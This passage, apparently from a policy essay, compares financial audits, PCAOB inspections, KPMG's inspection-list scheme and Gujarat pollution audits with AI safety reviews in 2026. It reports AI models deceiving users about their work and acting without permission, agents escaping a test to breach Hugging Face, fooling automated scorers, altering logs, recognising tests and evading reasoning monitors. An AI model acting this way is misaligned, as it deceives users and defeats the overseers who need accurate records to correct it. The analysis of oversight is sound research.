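The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC oversees, to inspect audit firms. Its staff examine parts of selected audits and publish a report on each firm. Audit firms don't choose or pay their inspectors, and most of the funding comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers.

### What the reviews cost

When section 404 took effect in 2004, American companies with floats below $75 million could delay complying, so otherwise similar companies with floats of $70 million and $80 million faced different rules. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this difference as a natural experiment, along with a rule that let foreign companies under $700 million delay only the auditor's part.

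Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which is roughly what its supporters wanted. But complying was expensive, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies, apparently because investors thought the costs outweighed the benefit of more reliable accounts. The comparison is weak evidence about very large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. It also dates from the early years, when the rules for auditors were strictest.

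Those rules, in the PCAOB's Auditing Standard 2, required auditors to test a very wide range of controls every year, gather much of the evidence themselves, and give an opinion on how well management had assessed the controls. Companies complained that auditors spent a lot of time on controls that could hardly affect the accounts.

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced Standard 2 with Standard 5. Auditors now start with the accounts most likely to contain a serious error and with controls at the top of the company, such as supervision by the board, and work down only as far as the risk justifies. At a software company with complicated contracts, they should do more testing of how it records sales and less of how it handles petty cash. Auditors can rely more on tests by the company's own staff and on what they learned in earlier years, and they no longer give a separate opinion on management's assessment.

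This is very close to what Karnofsky recommends for AI companies. A 2009 survey by the SEC's economists found that average compliance costs had fallen since the change. But *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that smaller companies still paid proportionately more for the control audit, so Standard 5 had not fully adapted the work to a company's size.

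The total cost of complying with section 404 is still uncertain. Auditors usually include the control audit in one overall fee, and companies can't easily separate the staff time and software they use for compliance from what they would have needed anyway. GAO found in 2025 that these problems limited the data on compliance costs, though the burden was clearly heavier for small companies relative to their size.

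The effect on quality is harder to judge than the effect on cost. Within a few years of the change, PCAOB inspectors were criticising many control audits for relying on too little evidence. Pressure from inspectors seems to have improved the audits. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm's auditors later issued more negative opinions on controls, including to clients whose accounts did contain errors. They also charged more. So some of the saving from Standard 5 may have come from skipping useful work.

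### Weaknesses that nobody reported

To measure what a review misses, researchers need cases where a problem definitely existed. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, found them among companies that had to restate their accounts (publish corrections to figures they had already released). They selected those that could be shown to have had control weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, then read their control reports from that time.

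Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had usually agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness fell over time.

The share of all weaknesses that SOX 404 reviews miss may be lower than two-thirds, because a company that finds a weakness and fixes it promptly may never have to restate its accounts, and so never enters the sample. Suppose 300 companies have a material weakness, and reviews catch it at 200 of them. Most of these fix the problem, and only 20 later restate. Of the 100 companies whose reviews missed the weakness, 40 restate. A researcher who looks only at the 60 companies that restated will find that a third had given a warning, although the reviews caught two-thirds of the weaknesses. The share missed could also be higher than two-thirds, since some companies miss a weakness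 and never discover the error it caused. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies that never restated.

Compliance fatigue could explain the falling rate of warnings, but so could the lighter testing under Standard 5, or companies having fixed the easy problems first, as factories may have done under the pollution planning rules.

Fatigue can't explain misses in the first year of reporting. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 344 companies that correctly reported material weaknesses in their controls in 2004 with 56 that had to amend their first control reports to admit them. The 56 tended to be larger, to use a Big Four audit firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC), and to pay their auditors relatively more for non-audit services.

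Rice and Weber found the same three patterns in their larger study. They also found that companies needing to raise money were less likely to report a weakness. These findings fit the view that reviewers who depend on a client are lenient, since an auditor who also sells the client other services has more to lose by annoying it. But these are correlations, and a large company's weaknesses may be harder for its auditor to spot because the company is more complicated.

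Companies that had recently changed their auditor or management were more likely to report a weakness. A new auditor may notice problems the old one had stopped seeing, or may have less of a relationship with the company to protect. New managers can also blame a problem on their predecessors, which makes it much easier to admit. These explanations would lead to different remedies, and the study can't separate them.

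A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu examined what happened to companies that had not reported weak controls before restating their accounts. According to the American Accounting Association, 659 companies restated between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. Among all the companies that acknowledged a weakness, about 30% had done so before restating, which is close to the earlier result.

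*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (UConn School of Business, 2015) reports that a lack of enforcement undermines the rule. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had failed to report a weakness in their financial controls were no more likely to be punished. Those that had reported one were more likely to face a class action and to replace their managers, perhaps because they could not claim ignorance. A manager who understood this would have a reason not to look too hard for weaknesses. AI companies could face the same problem if a candid risk report became evidence against them in court while a vague one did not.

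### Companies without an outside check

If outside auditors help uncover weaknesses, exempt companies should leave more of them unreported. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) compared audit fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies and estimated that the exemption saved a total of $388 million between 2007 and 2014.

On the other side, they estimated $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that did not fix weaknesses they had failed to report. They also estimated that the companies' market value would have fallen by $935 million sooner if investors had known about the weaknesses. Nobody can observe an unreported weakness directly, so both figures depend on estimates of how many exempt companies had one.

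When a share price stays too high for a year, buyers lose money but sellers gain it, so it would be misleading to add the two costs together and conclude that the exemption cost four times what it saved. The lost operating performance is a more straightforward cost, and it alone is nearly twice the savings in fees, although those savings don't include any staff time that companies would have spent helping the auditor.

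Every exempt company could save on fees, but the losses were concentrated at those with unreported weaknesses. A survey could therefore find that nearly all exempt companies were glad to be exempt, even if the exemption did more harm than good.

*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* gives more credit to companies that review themselves. Among companies with a market value below $150 million, the smallest had to start assessing their own controls, without an auditor's opinion. Their likelihood of material misstatements then fell by more than that of slightly larger companies whose controls were already audited. The audited companies had started about three years earlier, so they may already have made the easy improvements. But the study is good evidence that an internal review can improve a company's work even if nobody outside checks it.

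Both results can be true, because managers who have to examine their controls may find and fix many problems yet be reluctant to announce the ones they can't fix. An outside auditor would then be most useful for the problems that remain.

### Who inspects the auditors

PCAOB inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and other firms at least once every three years. Their main measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, which means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk and some at random (Flook, 2026), so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

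The latest results, from Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, cover 780 audits at 143 firms.

| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six global networks, US (Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
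| Other US firms | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These would be remarkable improvements for a single year, but the longer record is erratic. According to Thomson Reuters, the Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, stayed there for another year, then fell to 20% and then 8%. The quality of their audits is unlikely to have changed that much in each direction, so part of the change may come from how strictly the inspectors judged.

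George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, raises this doubt in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). By his calculation, a fall this large at the Big Four would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times, and the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge a draft finding before publication. The previous year's Big Four reports all had the same date, while the new ones were dated over a span of nine weeks. Kramer thinks this could mean that the board or the SEC removed some findings, but he admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

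The table offers some evidence for and against this. Small American firms also improved a great deal, so leniency towards the four most powerful firms can't fully explain the results. A softer standard for everyone would explain the small firms' improvement, but not why foreign members of the same global networks did slightly worse. Audit regulators around the world also reported a small rise in problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. American firms may really have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient mainly with American firms.

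In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own association, treats the results as meaningful progress but cautions that inspections are not meant to be a complete assessment of a firm. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the board was still trying to identify what had produced the results. Restatements should eventually help settle the matter, since better audits in 2025 should lead to fewer corrections over the next few years.

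Other parts of the system have become less demanding. Cornerstone Research (2026) counted 28 cases the PCAOB completed against auditors in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that total fines halved to about $17.6 million. In June 2026 Logothetis outlined plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

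The board is also reconsidering QC 1000, a new standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The standard had been due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). In a release, the PCAOB (2026) asked whether it imposes costs that aren't needed to meet its goals. As with the cuts to Anthropic's policy, outsiders can't easily tell whether a cheaper standard would be weaker, especially if inspectors are becoming more lenient at the same time.

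### The inspection lists at KPMG

A firm's inspection results can also improve because it knows which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about the inspectors' plans. Over the next two years, people at the PCAOB leaked more lists of planned inspections to the firm.

KPMG staff used lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine to go back over those audits. They revised the working papers after the firm had already issued its opinions to investors. The scheme ended in 2017, after someone inside KPMG reported it. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

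Suppose a firm signs 1,000 audits a year, 200 of them deficient, and inspectors plan to look at 50. On average they will pick 10 deficient ones and report a deficiency rate of 20%. If the firm sees the list beforehand and repairs those 10, the inspectors will report a rate of zero, while 190 of the 1,000 audits are still deficient. This would happen even if the inspectors were fully independent and read every page of the files.

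The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams, including some that an earlier SEC order required the firm to give. Some staff lowered their own passing scores, and at times passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. The firm would have had excellent records of completed training, although its staff knew much less than the records implied.

KPMG's staff put a great deal of effort into cheating this way. They cared so much about the inspection results that they worked on the sampled audits instead of on their audits as a whole. Stricter penalties for a bad inspection would probably have made the lists even more tempting. It would have been more useful to keep the sample secret until the audits were finished, or to add a few unlisted audits at the last minute.

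### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence from financial audits is mostly observational, so it can't show for certain that an auditor's dependence on clients causes leniency. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that comes much closer to doing so.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could disqualify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

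By the time the experiment began, nobody involved thought the audits were reliable. The regulator barely examined the reports because it assumed they were wrong. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the required samples would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors must therefore have reported numbers they had not measured.

The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

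- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

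Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made back-checks at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect these visits. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a mixture of fine particles and droplets, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. An invented reading in that band let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

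Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them, since auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement came from the new terms of work, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. It also can't be due to auditors just having more money, because a firm could have spent its extra income on better work at all its plants.

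Plants also cut their pollution under the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

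The number of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above. Owners of less polluting plants could therefore mostly ignore an accurate report.

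The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of each. There is weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus: under the new system, reported pollution fell from season to season during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began. The researchers took the gradual fall as a sign that plants were cleaning up, but the jump suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution, perhaps more so as they learned that a bad back-check had no clear consequence.

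The parts also support each other. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would have plenty of customers despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They also warned that the results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

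### What carries over to AI reviews

Assigning reviewers and paying them from a central fund are the changes that would most directly remove a company's power to reward a lenient reviewer. Neither requires agreement on how to measure a model's danger. Random assignment would be harder with AI than with factories, because few organisations are qualified and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

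In any field, the price of a review can also suggest whether the reviewers did the work. Audits in Gujarat cost less than the sampling they supposedly included, so an outsider could have guessed, without visiting a plant, that auditors were skipping work. A regulator could compare the hours in an AI reviewer's contract with the work its report describes, although a generous budget would not prove that the reviewer did the work well.

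Back-checks are more difficult for AI models than for chimneys. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong. Two teams that test the same model for dangerous abilities may get very different scores because one is better at eliciting them. If the second team finds more, the first may have been honest but less skilled, and if it finds less, the first did not necessarily exaggerate. A bonus for matching the second team's result could encourage both teams to use the same standard methods and miss the same abilities.

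A second reviewer can check some claims in an AI review much as a pollution auditor can repeat a chimney reading. The reviewer can check whether a safety filter was running on a certain day, whether the company ran a test it recorded, or whether a sample of transcripts contains an incident the first reviewer missed. But these checks can't settle whether a company was right to judge that a model falls just short of a capability threshold.

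Gujarat's false reports were also easy to spot when the readings were viewed together, because thousands fell just below a fixed limit. An AI developer makes only a few threshold judgments a year, often against criteria it has recently reworded. Even if reviewers leaned towards "just below" every time, a similar pattern could take many years to emerge.

Corrections are also rarer in AI safety than in accounting. AI companies have sometimes corrected their own safety findings, as Anthropic did in August 2026, but no comparable rule requires them to reopen an old risk assessment when new evidence contradicts it. Even accurate pollution audits changed little at the plants that faced no penalty, so an AI reviewer who finds a serious problem will also need someone with the power and will to act on it.

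## What AI safety reviews have caught and missed so far

In September 2026, researchers at OpenAI found serious problems in a new model during testing, and the company cancelled its release. This is one of the clearest cases so far of a safety review changing a major decision at an AI company. Other reviews that year missed existing dangers, or reached reasonable conclusions that their evidence could not support.

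### The model that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

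OpenAI's decision to cancel a valuable product over faults that nobody outside the company knew about suggests that its reviews were not purely for show. However, it had unusually strong reasons to be careful that month. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day. A model that misled its users could have caused another public embarrassment within weeks of its launch. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a similar result without outside scrutiny.

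OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". It is less clear who made the final decision, though OpenAI's framework leaves such decisions to the company's leadership. The framework's thresholds cover what a model can do, but Astra's faults were in how it behaved, so a review that only compared its abilities with the thresholds might have missed them.

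It is also hard to estimate how much OpenAI lost by cancelling the model. OpenAI gave up an October launch, and it might have announced the model at its developer conference the following day. But GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the company had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. It also expected its next models to be more capable. A company probably loses much less by cancelling one model when it releases several a month than when it releases one a year.

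A safety review in summer 2026 delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra and changed its safeguards, but did not stop the release. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the delay. OpenAI restarted its main paused training run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September.

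### The staff survey behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research as very low. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

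Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. METR, which saw the questions and summaries of Anthropic's follow-up, found that five of the 16 had first chosen an answer above the lowest. Anthropic messaged these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a "no". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

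The miscounted answer made little difference by itself. A bigger problem was that the form's lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 1% would have produced the same result as sixteen who all thought it was 45%, although only the first group would support a rating of "very low".

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff in the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also checked the unwelcome answers more closely, following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, though METR had no reason to think that it had put strong pressure on them.

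METR also objected to the reasoning based on the survey, because AI that did all the engineering and experiments could speed up progress dangerously even if people still chose the direction of research. Showing that a model cannot entirely replace researchers is therefore not enough to show that the risk is very low.

In its executive summary, METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on that evidence alone. It still agreed with the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and because nobody had credibly reported the model doing so during its months of public use.

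This is fairly good evidence, since automated research on a dangerous scale would be hard to overlook. But Anthropic did not have those months of experience when it released the model, and a company that relies on such evidence can learn whether a release was safe only after making it.

METR's ratings understate the disagreement. METR rated several problems significant and none critical, but it would probably have rated some critical without the outside evidence. A manager who checked only for critical problems would have missed how serious the disagreement was.

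The official review began on 6 March, and METR gave Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic already had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so the review probably improved the public record, but it came much too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6.

### Whether METR became more lenient

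METR's criticism became harsher over its first three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, the opposite of what we would expect if working with the same company repeatedly makes an outside reviewer more lenient. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that a model would deliberately undermine people's work or safeguards. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the same risk for a newer model.

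| Review | Subject | METR's verdict on the argument | METR's verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Mostly clear, though some conclusions might be overconfident | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several supporting claims were weak without more analysis | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
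| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Inadequate to establish the conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence |

METR does not appear to have become more lenient in its reviews of Anthropic. It published its May verdict even though it wanted to keep working with the company, which had the right to veto publication. METR's review of Anthropic's next risk report, which came out on 5 November 2026, went further and found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

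METR's more critical later reviews do not prove that it became stricter, because the cases it had to judge also changed. Opus 4.6 was more capable than the models in the first review, so Anthropic needed better evidence to show that the model was safe. The May review was also about a different danger. METR may have applied the same standard throughout and found the later arguments weaker.

However, the first three reviews relied increasingly on the fact that nothing had gone wrong. In October, METR relied partly on experience with earlier models. In March, it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and by May the incident-free period had grown to months. Such a period is much weaker evidence about sabotage than about automated research, because a model that was sabotaging people's work might hide it. The space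 shuttle engineers also became more confident after every safe return, although METR at least said how much its confidence depended on the track record.

### A danger missing from the February report

Anthropic later admitted a mistake in its February report that was outside the two areas METR reviewed. It concerned the company's filters against biological weapons, which did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to Constantin. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have alerted a reviewer to the traffic.

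METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. A closer reading of them might not have helped, since Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of every way to access the models and check each one, or read the raw transcripts.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a Claude model to search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it now thought other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely. In August, it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

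This is a good example of a recurring review correcting an earlier one. But the gap had ended in April, so the August report probably gave Anthropic a place to admit the mistake rather than helping it find the gap.

In a less encouraging example from the same August report, Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft with the company's internal messages, documents and code. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fully address them. It said two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

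Anthropic published that report on the last day its policy allowed, so the deadline seems to have limited how much it could correct its argument in response to the criticism. But according to Claude's review, senior staff seriously debated whether to raise the rating for misalignment, and Anthropic eventually raised it to reflect its uncertainty.

### Which review should have foreseen the Hugging Face breach

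In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. Several safety reviews had taken place in the months before, but none was well placed to prevent the incident.

The release review of GPT-5.6 Sol could have been right about the product and still have covered little of the danger inside OpenAI. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and METR (2026) had also evaluated it before release. But a release review mainly has to establish whether customers can use a model safely with the safeguards in the finished product. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended these safeguards to all its internal evaluations. The review also did not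 cover the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

METR addressed a more relevant question in its review of agents inside four AI companies, and concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible. This was a reasonable general warning, but the assessment period ended on 16 March, before OpenAI began training the research model, so the review could not have identified the particular model or test.

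The law left a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that EU law requires companies to report serious incidents and secure a model once they place the model on the market. These duties may not cover a research model kept inside the company. California does require summaries of risks from internal use, but a summary every three months would help little with a test that became dangerous within weeks.

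The people running the test were in a better position to stop it. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled another security incident in early July did not know how significant the earlier observations were. OpenAI already had some of the information needed to prevent the breach, but that information had not reached the people who could act on it.

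OpenAI had reason to treat an alert more seriously than usual, because two employees had already warned executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate. Still, these decisions are easy to judge too harshly in hindsight, because on-call staff may see many harmless alerts and outsiders know about this alert only because a breach followed.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. It would be more convincing if the system caught a kind of misbehaviour that its designers had not seen.

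This was also a safety test OpenAI was running to learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need. A reviewer using a checklist that covered only whether the company had tested the models for dangerous cyber abilities would have counted the test in the company's favour.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate independently. They published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They could study how the agents behaved during the attack but not the warnings in May and June, so most of what the public knows about how OpenAI missed those warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

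### From missing system cards to late reviews

In 2025, critics of AI safety reviews complained more often about missing documents and rushed tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July, also without one.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess some of its newest models, down from several months in the past. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true. Automated tests are faster, but people may need weeks to notice an ability that nobody thought to test for.

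Even then, companies sometimes chose to wait. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a model it planned to let anyone download, to run more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that Altman, the chief executive, said the company could not take the model back after releasing its weights. OpenAI released it the following month.

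Under California's SB 53, the largest developers now take a legal risk if they release a new frontier model without any safety document. Some developers also record later corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the changes made after publication, including one to match the wording of an earlier commitment more accurately. The card also shows that some documents still arrive late. Anthropic added a link to its sabotage report on 10 February, at least four days after publishing the card.

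That is a small delay compared with the weeks or months that outside reviewers usually need. It is harder to tell whether testers now get enough time before a release, because a system card published on launch day may still describe a rushed review. Complaints of haste from OpenAI's own staff in 2026 suggest that some testers do not get enough time.

### When models recognise the test

Models also now often recognise when someone is testing them, a problem that more time would not solve. A model might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as surgical staff followed the checklist more often when observers were in the room. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March 2026 was that this could have weakened the results of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and thought there might be more.

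Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it recognises as tests, but misbehaves in 2% of all others. If it recognises none of 500 tests, reviewers should see about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it recognises 90% of them, reviewers should see about one, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that they will see none. They could run every test correctly, read every result and still approve a model that misbehaves in 2% of real tasks.

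Developers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but that method also has limits. OpenAI found that Astra models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning when testers instructed them to. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. That comparison is somewhat less reassuring because a model that can hide its reasoning might also appear to behave better than it does. But the evidence of evasion came mainly from tests that asked for it, so it does not show that Astra evaded monitoring on its own.

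Models may also interfere with the records reviewers rely on. According to Forlini, many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately, and some altered logs of their own actions. A reviewer who saw only the scores or the altered logs could have reached the wrong conclusion. The agents made less effort to avoid people than to avoid automated checks, which is a reason to have people read some of the original transcripts.

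Tests can still catch serious problems in advanced models, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a model deceives its testers, that is good evidence that something is wrong, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. When a model passes, reviewers also have to consider whether it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

### What a run of passes can prove

A long run of passed reviews may be a sign that a company's reviews are a formality. If a sound review would stop 10% of releases, each release has a 90% chance of passing. The chance of 12 passes in a row is then 0.9^12, or about 28%, so a record of 12 passes is quite compatible with a sound review. The chance of 30 in a row is only about 4%, so a record that long should make people suspicious.

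But nobody knows how many releases a sound review would stop, and the answer depends heavily on this number.

| Share of releases a sound review would stop | Chance of 12 straight passes | Chance of 30 straight passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 55% |
| 10% | 28% | 4% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.1% |

If a company's developers fix most problems before the final review, even 30 passes could be normal. So a company with an excellent safety programme could have the same record as one with a meaningless final review.

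The calculation also treats each release as an independent test of the review, but successive models often share training methods and safeguards. Suppose 30 releases consist of six families of five models, and every model in a family would get the same verdict. The record then contains only six independent results, and a sound review that would stop 10% of families has a 53% chance of passing all six.

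Public records are also biased towards passes. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, but a list of launches cannot include any model the company cancelled. To calculate a meaningful pass rate, an outsider would need to know about every model the company considered releasing.

A company can also pass more models by changing its criteria. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. By August 2026, it covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Constantin notes that Anthropic acknowledged its models might give relevant attackers significant help but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but results from before and after the change should not be counted together.

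OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its safety testing can stop a release, which a long run of passes could not show. It does not show how many dangerous models the company would miss. If a sound review would stop 10% of releases, a review that caught only half of those models would still have about a 79% chance of stopping at least one of 30 releases.

Counting only passes and cancellations misses much of what a review can achieve. GPT-6 Astra would count as a pass, even though its review delayed the model and led OpenAI to strengthen its security.

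## Which designs keep a repeated review substantive

Skipped steps, false records, inattention and late findings require different remedies, so most companies would need several, and any remedy can also become a formality.

### Seeded faults

Many airports test their security screeners on the job with threat image projection, a system that adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it then learn that the threat was fictitious. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

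Seeded faults measure reviewers' attention and may also improve it by making real threats seem less rare. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for a T or an O among 24 similar shapes. When the researchers mixed 50 extra trials with known targets into 150 ordinary ones, the students found 76% of the ordinary targets, up from 68%, without raising more false alarms. In another experiment, all the extra targets were the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other letter.

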